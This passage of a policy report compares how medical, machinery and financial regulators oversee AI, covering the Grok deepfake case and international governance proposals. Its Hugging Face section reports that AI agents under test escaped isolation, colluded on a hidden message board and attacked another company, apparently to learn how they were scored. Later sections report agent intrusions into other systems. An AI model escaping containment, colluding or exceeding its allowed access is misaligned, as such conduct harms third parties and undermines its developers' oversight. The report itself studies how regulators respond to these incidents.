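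The FDA has not decided how to treat such updates. The options in its paper range from having the manufacturer record the change in its own quality files to requiring FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. All else being equal, authorisation would be the safest option for patients, but a slow review could leave hospitals using an old model with a known flaw.

The FDA is also considering whether to let model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file, with the developer's permission, when they apply for approval. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the drug industry, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company that uses the capsule.

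Such a file would help because the model affects safety in ways that the device manufacturer can't fully see. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) mentions the model's refusals, content policies and version control. A model might, for example, refuse to discuss an overdose because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. But a developer may not file one if it earns little from medicine or has an embarrassing test result. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device, so the file would inform the FDA's review without making the developer answerable for the model. The EU's AI Act is stricter. It requires model providers to give companies that build on their models information about capabilities and limitations, and the AI Office can enforce this duty.

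### Why machinery moved to its own law

Annex I of the EU's AI Act sorts product laws into two groups, which determine how much of the Act applies directly to products that contain AI. Under Section A, which includes medical devices, toys and lifts, a product with high-risk AI has to meet the requirements of both the Act and the product law. Under Section B, which includes aircraft and cars, very little of the Act applies directly, but the EU takes account of its requirements when it writes rules for those products.

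Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the digital omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that applying the AI Act and the 2023 Machinery Regulation together might lead to overlaps, and that the specific nature of machinery justifies a sectoral approach.

A harvester might have a camera system that stops the blades when a person comes near. Under the original plan, the manufacturer would have had to show that the harvester met machinery law and that the camera system met the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Now the manufacturer will deal only with machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, including quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply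 by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for medical devices also start.

The change affects which rules apply more than who enforces them. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the authority that already checks a Section A product normally checks its AI as well, so in most countries the same machinery inspectorate would have visited the manufacturer either way. Moving the requirements into a law the inspectorate knows does not change how well it understands AI, but it does give the inspectorate a single set of requirements, which the Commission can adapt to the way machines injure people.

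If the Commission misses the date, the harvester's camera system will have no specific AI requirements, and the EU has already postponed its high-risk rules once. The rules could also drift apart. A start-up that sells the same camera software for harvesters and lifts would have to follow the machinery version of the AI requirements for harvesters and the AI Act for lifts. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that inconsistency cost American companies more than duplication, so a reform meant to cut costs could increase them. To limit this risk, the omnibus lets machinery manufacturers rely on the AI Act's technical standards until machinery has its own.

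The omnibus also narrows what counts as high-risk AI inside any of these products. An AI component counts only if it has a safety function or its failure would endanger people or property. AI that saves fuel would normally fall outside. A harvester's voice assistant built on a general-purpose model might also fall outside, unless it could start the blades after mishearing a command. In either case the AI Office would still supervise the model, because the move to Section B changed only the rules for systems.

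### Switching off duplicate duties

Products that stay in Section A get narrower relief from the AI Act. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular duties where product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. It must adopt the detailed measures by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start to apply to these products.

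For a triage tool that is a medical device, the Commission would have to compare the AI Act with device law duty by duty. Both require the manufacturer to manage risks, so the Commission might set aside much of the AI Act's risk-management requirements. It would have less reason to set aside the Act's data rules, which address bias more directly than device law does. Complying with those rules should also reveal the tool's weakness in some languages. But the manufacturer can check only the data it used itself, not the text its supplier used to train the model.

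Under Article 73 of the AI Act, medical device manufacturers report deaths and injuries through the medical device system and only have to report breaches of fundamental rights separately under the Act. This avoids two reports on the same injury, but AI authorities then depend on medical regulators to tell them about deaths that a model may have helped to cause.

The placement of medical devices in Section A is disputed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate revision of device law, to move them to Section B. The omnibus left them in Section A and gave them only the duty-by-duty remedy. Supporters of the move can argue that independent bodies already review most device software and that small firms struggle to comply with two laws. The strongest reply is in the preamble to the omnibus, which describes the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, because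 the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the decision on machinery, which rests on the fear of overlap.

The duty-by-duty approach looks better suited to medicine, because a triage tool can perform well on average and still fail one group of patients. But it requires the Commission to make difficult judgments about whether a clinical rule and an AI rule protect people equally well.

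The omnibus also shows that EU lawmakers do not think product knowledge is enough to assess AI in products. It creates separate codes for product types and AI technologies, so that a notified body's approval to assess high-risk products matches its competence. Bodies approved only under product law may assess some AI systems for 18 months, until January 2028. The AI rules for devices start that August, so by then bodies will need approval under the AI Act to continue this work.

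### Supervising a supplier that many banks share

Financial supervisors have gone further than medical ones in tracing risks back to suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA, shows why. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of suppliers' systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

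About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so they do not show how far banks depend on general-purpose models. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, which indicates concentration.

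Ordinary outsourcing rules make each bank responsible for its own suppliers. This works badly when hundreds of banks share a supplier, because no bank can see how many others would fail if the supplier did, and none has much power to make it change. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial supervisors some authority over the suppliers themselves.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use to identify the most important suppliers, as National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector* describes. One of the three leads oversight of each designated supplier and can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier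 refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. DORA adds supervision of suppliers to the euro area's already centralised supervision of large banks.

Britain's critical third parties regime comes from a 2023 law. The Treasury designates a supplier, normally on the advice of the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers). The three regulators can then make binding rules for the supplier, gather information and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024). The rules include six general principles that resemble those for regulated firms, according to *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Britain and the EU agreed in January 2026 to cooperate in overseeing shared suppliers, according to *UK Regulators Agree Deal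 to Coordinate With EU* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

| | EU (DORA) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Designated | 19 companies in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg |
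| Main power over the supplier | Inspections and recommendations | Binding rules and investigations |
| OpenAI or Anthropic designated | No | No |

Some of these companies belong to groups that train general-purpose models, including Google, which makes Gemini, Amazon and Microsoft. But the authorities designated the companies for cloud and other technology services. British oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to the financial sector, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

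Resilience mostly means that the service keeps running and recovers quickly after a failure. The regime is meant for events like the October 2025 outage, which affected numerous financial firms at once (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). But a model's behaviour can also get worse without an outage. If the developer behind the bank's customer service assistant releases an update that stops it recognising complaints from people in debt, the service keeps running, so the supplier may have broken no resilience rule, even if twenty banks use the same model and all start treating their customers worse at the same time.

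In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Bank of England rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In November the Treasury designated the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg and three suppliers of payment and other financial technology (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The law sets no limit on the number of suppliers, so the Treasury could still add a model developer. One reason to wait is that many banks reach models through cloud companies that the Treasury has already designated. Overseeing those companies can address outages but does little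 about the complaints that the assistant misses.

A list of critical suppliers also goes out of date. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, points to disruptive incidents that began at suppliers not on the EU's list. AI suppliers could become critical faster than most, since a bank can move its assistant to a new model in weeks. Overseeing designated suppliers also costs money, and British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover it, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

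### What each regulator can and cannot see

The three kinds of regulator have different knowledge of the same model.

| Regulator | What it knows well | What it mostly cannot see | Main way to find out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Clinical evidence and injuries to patients | How the developer trained and tested the model, and when it changes | Voluntary files from developers, an idea under discussion in the US; information that the AI Act requires model providers to share |
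| Machinery | How machines injure people, and whether guards and emergency stops work | Whether a model misreads a rare scene or command | Information from the manufacturer, under AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| Financial | Firms' contracts, shared suppliers and market movements | Why a model's behaviour changes | Powers over designated suppliers, mostly limited to resilience |

Some dangers are visible only to the sector regulator. In a Wharton School simulation that 凤凰网 describes, AI trading programs that never communicated drifted towards manipulating prices because each responded to the others' moves. Testing each program separately might have revealed nothing wrong. A market supervisor can compare trades across firms, and a medical regulator can notice that several hospitals report the same kind of missed emergency.

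There is less evidence on how well these regulators understand the models, and much of it is indirect. The best figures, from the Bank of England and FCA survey, are about banks. They still matter for supervisors, because a bank asked about its assistant often passes on its supplier's account. The most common difficulty that firms reported in governing AI, mentioned by 54%, was applying their usual checks to suppliers' models. The FDA has more experience of AI products than most regulators, but all of its roughly 1,500 authorisations were for other kinds of AI. It is considering whether independent organisations could run some of the tests for generative AI devices, which would bring in skills it may lack. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change.

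Regulators also learn by working with companies. The FCA's testing schemes let firms try out AI with the regulator watching, and the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on them for its examples of good and poor practice. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give firms in one of the schemes access to its Claude models. FCA staff can learn a good deal this way about how a bank uses a model but much less about how Anthropic trained it, and the arrangement gives them no power to ask for a change.

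More AI specialists would help each regulator question the companies it supervises, but a medical regulator with a hundred model testers would still need access to the model. Financial supervisors have a better starting point because DORA's registers already show which firms share a supplier. A similar register for medical devices, listing the model and version inside each one, would cost little compared with a testing team. If a national institute or the AI Office then found a fault in a model, the medical regulator could identify the same day which hospitals to warn.

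## Two incidents in 2026 and the authorities that responded

The faulty triage tool is an invented example, but two real incidents in 2026 tested many of the same authorities. In January, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people on the social network X, where anyone with an account could see what it was doing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

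### Who acted on Grok

Grok could edit a photo from a short written request, and many users asked it to undress the person shown. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the victims, and notes that users altered ordinary photos posted online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

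Authorities on three continents responded within weeks. The table lists the main responses in order of date.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Legal basis | What it could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 January | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National powers over online services | Block the service | Blocked Grok, then restored access within weeks |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, or ask a court to have it blocked | Opened an investigation, still without a finding in October |
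| 16 January | California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Sue | Sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Fine X up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Opened an investigation, still undecided in December |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | Data protection law | Fine a company or order it to change how it uses personal data | Opened an investigation of X and xAI |
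| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | GDPR | The same, as lead authority for the EU | Opened an inquiry into X |
| By March | French prosecutors | Criminal law | Bring charges | Investigated |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X then restricted Grok's image editing. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

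X changed the product before any of the larger regulators made a decision, and before the Commission opened its case. It faced public anger, blocked access in Asia and several investigations at once, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. The countries that blocked Grok had the bluntest power and used it fastest. But a block gives people in the country only limited protection, because users elsewhere can still make images of them.

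### Where one regulator's power ended

The Grok case exposed a gap in British law. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally excludes images the chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with others on the service. If the images are pornographic, the service must check users' ages, but this does not protect the person depicted.

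Suppose a man uploads a photo of a colleague and asks Grok to undress her. If he does this on X, where other users can see the result, Ofcom can investigate whether X had assessed the risk and tried to prevent it. If he uses the standalone Grok service and keeps the image to himself, Ofcom can't investigate how the image was made, although the software and the victim are the same. He would still be committing a crime, because since 6 February British law has forbidden creating or requesting such an image as well as sharing it, but prosecuting users does not make the company fix its chatbot.

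The ICO could reach conduct that Ofcom could not, because data protection law applies to the use of someone's photo whether or not anyone else sees the result. It opened its own investigation on the day that Ofcom explained the gap. The investigation covers X and xAI and the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies built in adequate safeguards. The ICO's power is also limited, since an image of an invented child may involve nobody's personal data. Criminal law has to deal with such images.

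Ofcom ruled out a case about the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, but it was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate the company's age checks for pornography. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, overstates Ofcom's statement a little by recording it as a finding that xAI was outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

In February and March, Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, so it did not have to rely only on what the company told it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that in certain circumstances accounts without a verified adult age could still see pornography on X. The fault was not directly connected to Grok, and X corrected it when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, setting aside the duties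 on children's access, in order to finish sooner. It must issue provisional findings and hear X's reply before it can decide.

### Duplicated work in Europe

The most obvious duplication is between Ofcom and the Commission. Both are asking whether X assessed the risks of illegal images and did enough to reduce them, and both are dealing with the same Dublin company. The ICO and the Irish authority also overlap on personal data. Before Brexit, a single lead authority would have handled the privacy case for Britain as well. Now X has to answer each regulator separately, and the regulators don't have to reach the same conclusion.

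Some of this repetition is useful. Ofcom used test accounts to gather its own evidence, and such evidence makes a second regulator worth having. The Commission's case also depends on how much of its own service a platform must include when it assesses its risks, a question of EU law that no British decision could settle.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial" subject but classed the risk as low. On protecting minors, the reports dealt mostly with age checks and access to the platform.

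Vergnolle wants the Commission to state that a platform cannot leave a built-in service out of its risk assessments. The answer will also matter for the AI Act, because the preamble to the EU's digital omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI inside a very large platform. If a platform left out its chatbot, the AI Office could still use its own power to investigate, but it would have to find the problem in some other way.

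The Commission had not published a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She regards the case as the easiest kind for the DSA, since nobody seriously disputes that child abuse images are illegal, and asks what hope there is for disputed subjects such as disinformation if enforcement fails here. She also notes US government pressure to scale back enforcement of the law. Such pressure is a reason for the Commission to handle the case, because a single member state would be easier to influence, but it also means that the whole EU would be affected if the Commission gave in.

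### The EU's ban

EU lawmakers did not wait for the investigation. During negotiations on the omnibus, they added a prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, had backed what officials called the "Grok amendment".

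The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity, where that person has not explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- It intended the system to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

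Grok's image editor in early January would probably have met the second description, because users needed only a photo and a sentence, and the same request worked repeatedly. The main dispute would be whether xAI had reasonable safeguards. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider does not have to make misuse impossible, but its measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of misuse enough in the particular case, allowing for the tricks that users can be expected to try. Which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the provider released the system. A company that runs a chatbot on its own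 website can monitor misuse and change a filter quickly, while one that published its model for anyone to download can do much less about existing copies.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator to make something else therefore does not break the ban. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also excluded cartoons and physically impossible bodies, as well as medical images and virtual fitting rooms where the person consents or no intimate parts are visible. Researchers may test whether a system produces child abuse material if they do so to check its compliance.

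These details partly answer Vergnolle's question of whether the EU needed another law or more energetic use of the ones it had. The Commission already had a case against X under the DSA. But the DSA's duties to assess systemic risks apply only to very large platforms, and many of the sites that exist to undress people are much smaller. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the AI Act's existing transparency rules, which have required labels on deepfakes since August. Those rules would not have helped much either, because a label only tells viewers that a humiliating image is fake.

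Enforcement is also weakest for the smaller sites. The AI Office supervises Grok, but national authorities supervise sites that run on somebody else's model. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium expected its telecommunications regulator to take on the work, but its parliament had not voted on the law or set a date for a vote.

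Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online the day the ban took effect, and that most could be reached from at least two EU countries. These sites were not necessarily breaking the law, since a site that reliably verified consent could be legal, but outsiders could not verify their safeguards. One day is also too short to judge enforcement. A strict authority in one country can start a procedure that binds the others, so the ban does not depend on every country being ready, though at least one has to act.

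### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company.

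METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored their test rather than stealing the answers, whereas early reports held that they wanted to cheat. METR's account is more detailed than any public authority's, but METR has no legal powers, so it depended on OpenAI for its evidence and could not order the company to change anything.

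### Who had a right to know

The European Commission had the strongest claim to be told about the break-in. Since August 2025, providers of models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's code of practice for models, which OpenAI signed, asks for a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model. But Gao reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, a legislator, that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Benifei may not know everything the Office received, but his account is the best public evidence of when any authority learned of the break-in.

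The Act also may not have required a report. Breaking into a software platform might not count as a serious incident, depending on what the agents damaged or copied.

California's position was similar. Its frontier law was in force, but nobody died or was injured, so the break-in did not count as a reportable loss of control. The law's rule on models that deceive their developers does not cover evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. One could argue that the rule applies here because a hacking test is not designed to bring out deception and a hidden message board is deceptive, but the state would still have to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

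Other authorities had less information. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work by agreement with companies and could not demand a report. If the agents reached personal data about people in Europe, data protection law would have required Hugging Face, which held the data, to notify a privacy authority within 72 hours. That authority might then have learned of the break-in without learning that the intruder was a model under test.

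### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers argue OpenAI's test falls outside the AI Act. They rely on Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it reaches the market. The provision protects scientific freedom and lets companies experiment without first satisfying rules written for finished products. This usually poses little risk to the public, because a bad model does no harm if it stays in the laboratory.

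Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but a court that followed the Act's definition closely would probably not accept the argument that the agents' escape from the laboratory into Hugging Face's systems was such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check compliance. A hospital trying out a triage tool on its wards fits this definition, but an accidental escape fits it poorly.

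A better reply depends on which models took part. The exemption applies only to work done before a model goes on the market. Stan described one of the two models as OpenAI's flagship, Sol, which suggests that it was already on the market. If so, the Commission could argue that OpenAI still had to reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents while testing Sol. Under the Act's preamble, providers should manage such risks throughout a model's life, which supports this argument. The argument would not apply to a model that OpenAI had not yet released, although agents running on it may have done the same things that night.

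Even under the exemption, Article 2 requires research and testing to comply with other EU law, and national laws against computer intrusion have no exception for AI companies. Those intrusion laws let authorities act once someone has broken into a system, but they don't authorize officials to inspect a test environment's containment beforehand.

The Commission could not have used enforcement powers over models in July, whatever the exemption means, because it gained them only on 2 August, days after OpenAI confirmed the break-in. According to Stan, the Commission can now evaluate models before release, but Article 2 leaves it unclear how far that power extends to models still in development.

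### Responses after the event

The authorities responded later, mostly under general law. The table compares what each authority could do in July with what it has done since.

| Authority | Right to a report in July | Power to stop the test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Probably, if the Act covered the test and the harm was serious enough | None until 2 August, disputed since | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October; reported plan for formal investigations |
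| California | Doubtful | Only through a court | Lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None | Only after an investigation into unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed in October |

The Commission asked both companies how they test and contain their models. It questioned Anthropic because that company had also disclosed that agents had left a test environment and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal case would require the Commission to take a position on the research exemption, and the companies could then ask the EU courts to review that position.

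California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The state can make that case without a right to advance notice, and the threat of damages or a court order may make all developers more careful about how they isolate their tests. But the state sued four months after the break-in. Foreseeability will also be hard to assess, because the attack was the first of its kind on record and a judge will have to decide what a careful company would have expected.

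The FTC's inquiry began in the summer and concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Hugging Face is a business rather than a consumer, so the link to consumer law is less direct than it would be for a faulty chatbot. The agency might argue that a company misled the public about its safety measures, but that argument would be harder to make against a company that had made no claims about them.

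These authorities now overlap because all three want to know how OpenAI contains its models. OpenAI may have to explain the same test environment to officials in Brussels, Washington and California, although it is not clear that any of them had the power to check it before the agents got out.

### Public products and private tests

Regulators had more laws to use against Grok, and they could also find out what had happened more easily. Journalists and campaigners could collect the images, victims could complain, and Ofcom could open an account and try the chatbot itself. The records of the Hugging Face break-in were mostly on OpenAI's computers, with some traces on Hugging Face's. An authority that did not know about the test had no reason to ask for these records.

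The two incidents also differed in what a country could do within its own territory. Indonesia could protect its internet users to some extent by blocking Grok, and Britain could threaten to do the same. No country could have blocked OpenAI's test, because it was never offered as a service, and the target could have been a company anywhere. Regulators usually have leverage over foreign companies because they control access to a national market, but that control helps little when the harm comes from a product that nobody is selling.

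The overlap in the Grok case was tolerable because the authorities had different powers. The ICO covered a service that Ofcom could not, and some countries blocked Grok while others were still gathering evidence. In the July incident, an authority needed to know that a company was running a large hacking test and needed the right to ask how the test was isolated. More regulators of the same kind would not have helped.

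The EU's response to Grok keeps the same boundary. According to the preamble, the new ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, and it applies to providers only once they put a system on the market or into service. This is sensible for image generators, because the capability harms people only when someone can use it. But a model that can break out of its test can cause damage before its developer decides whether to release it, so a reporting duty for such tests would have to start when containment fails, even if no one has been hurt yet.

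## Proposals for an international AI safety body

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Australian officials could examine the database, but OpenAI was an American company that answered mainly to authorities outside Australia. Two days before the disclosure, Australia had joined Finland and Norway's call for governments to consider an international institution for the most advanced models.

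### The current proposals

The Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to have models tested and independently evaluated before release. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its signatories also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

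The text leaves most of the design open. Verification could mean inspectors in a developer's offices, or only an agreed method for national testers, and the signatories mention no power to compel a company or a state. The institution also can't convene states when a model reaches a threshold unless someone has measured the model. For example, if the threshold is the ability to break into a power company's network without human help, and only the developer has tested for it, the institution will learn the result only if the developer or its government passes it on.

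Twenty countries signed at the launch on 21 September, counting Finland and Norway. They included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission also signed. The list stayed open, and four days later Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026, in Turkish) reported 26 signatory countries, with neither the United States nor China among them.

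Britain wants a similar agreement from the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

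The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The compact has no institution so far, and G20 agreements are not legally binding. Burnham is also asking other countries for independent checks that British law does not require; the institute tests models only when companies agree. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants the international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

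The compact's main advantage is its forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on removing any demanding provision.

National testing bodies already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, with the United States among its members. It mainly works on test methods. In one exercise, members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards worked better in some than in others. A network like this could find the weakness behind the faulty triage tool, but it could not make the provider fix it.

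Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The signatories recognised the network's role in making test results comparable across countries and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories also saw value in promptly sharing information on serious cyber and control incidents and on early signs of serious harm, which could cover an escape like the one in July even if nobody was hurt. But the declaration is only a promise, and Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it.

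The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who began a three-year term in February 2026 (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). The panel assesses evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, but it has no inspectors and no right to see a company's records. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in appeared about two months after the event, as the General Assembly opened. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants governments to go further and work towards a risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

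The UN Security Council, which can impose obligations on every member state, held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems for states and narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Council could in principle make such a ban binding, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto it.

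China has helped to start a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims are general, covering cooperation, global governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Kazakhstan also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, so support for the two initiatives overlaps.

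The narrowest arrangement may be the most practical. After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

None of these arrangements could yet compel a developer to do anything. The table shows how each might acquire some force.

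| Arrangement | Oversight tasks | How it could gain force |
|---|---|---|
| Institution in the Finnish and Norwegian call | Setting standards, enabling verification, convening states | A treaty that gives it access to models |
| Manchester Compact | Principles, with technical standards to follow | National laws that adopt the standards |
| Network of testing institutes | Comparable tests of models | Regulators that act on the results |
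| UN scientific panel | Assessing evidence | Governments that act on its advice |
| WAICO | General cooperation on AI governance | Rules its members have yet to agree |
| US–China channel | Exchanging information on incidents | Each side's interest in avoiding a crisis |

### The United States, China and the EU

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that proposals for international oversight of AI were a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg had offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative, which he described as partnerships among free-market economies that let companies build and invest (IANS, *US rejects global AI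 governance*, 2026).

The US government objects partly to who would do the overseeing. Trump has boasted of the criminal and regulatory power his administration already holds over AI companies, and the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A government that can act against developers directly gains less from an international body than one that cannot. The US might also have to share knowledge of its strongest models with rivals. These are serious reasons, but they are weaker when an American AI agent gets into an Australian database, because American officials do not answer to Australians.

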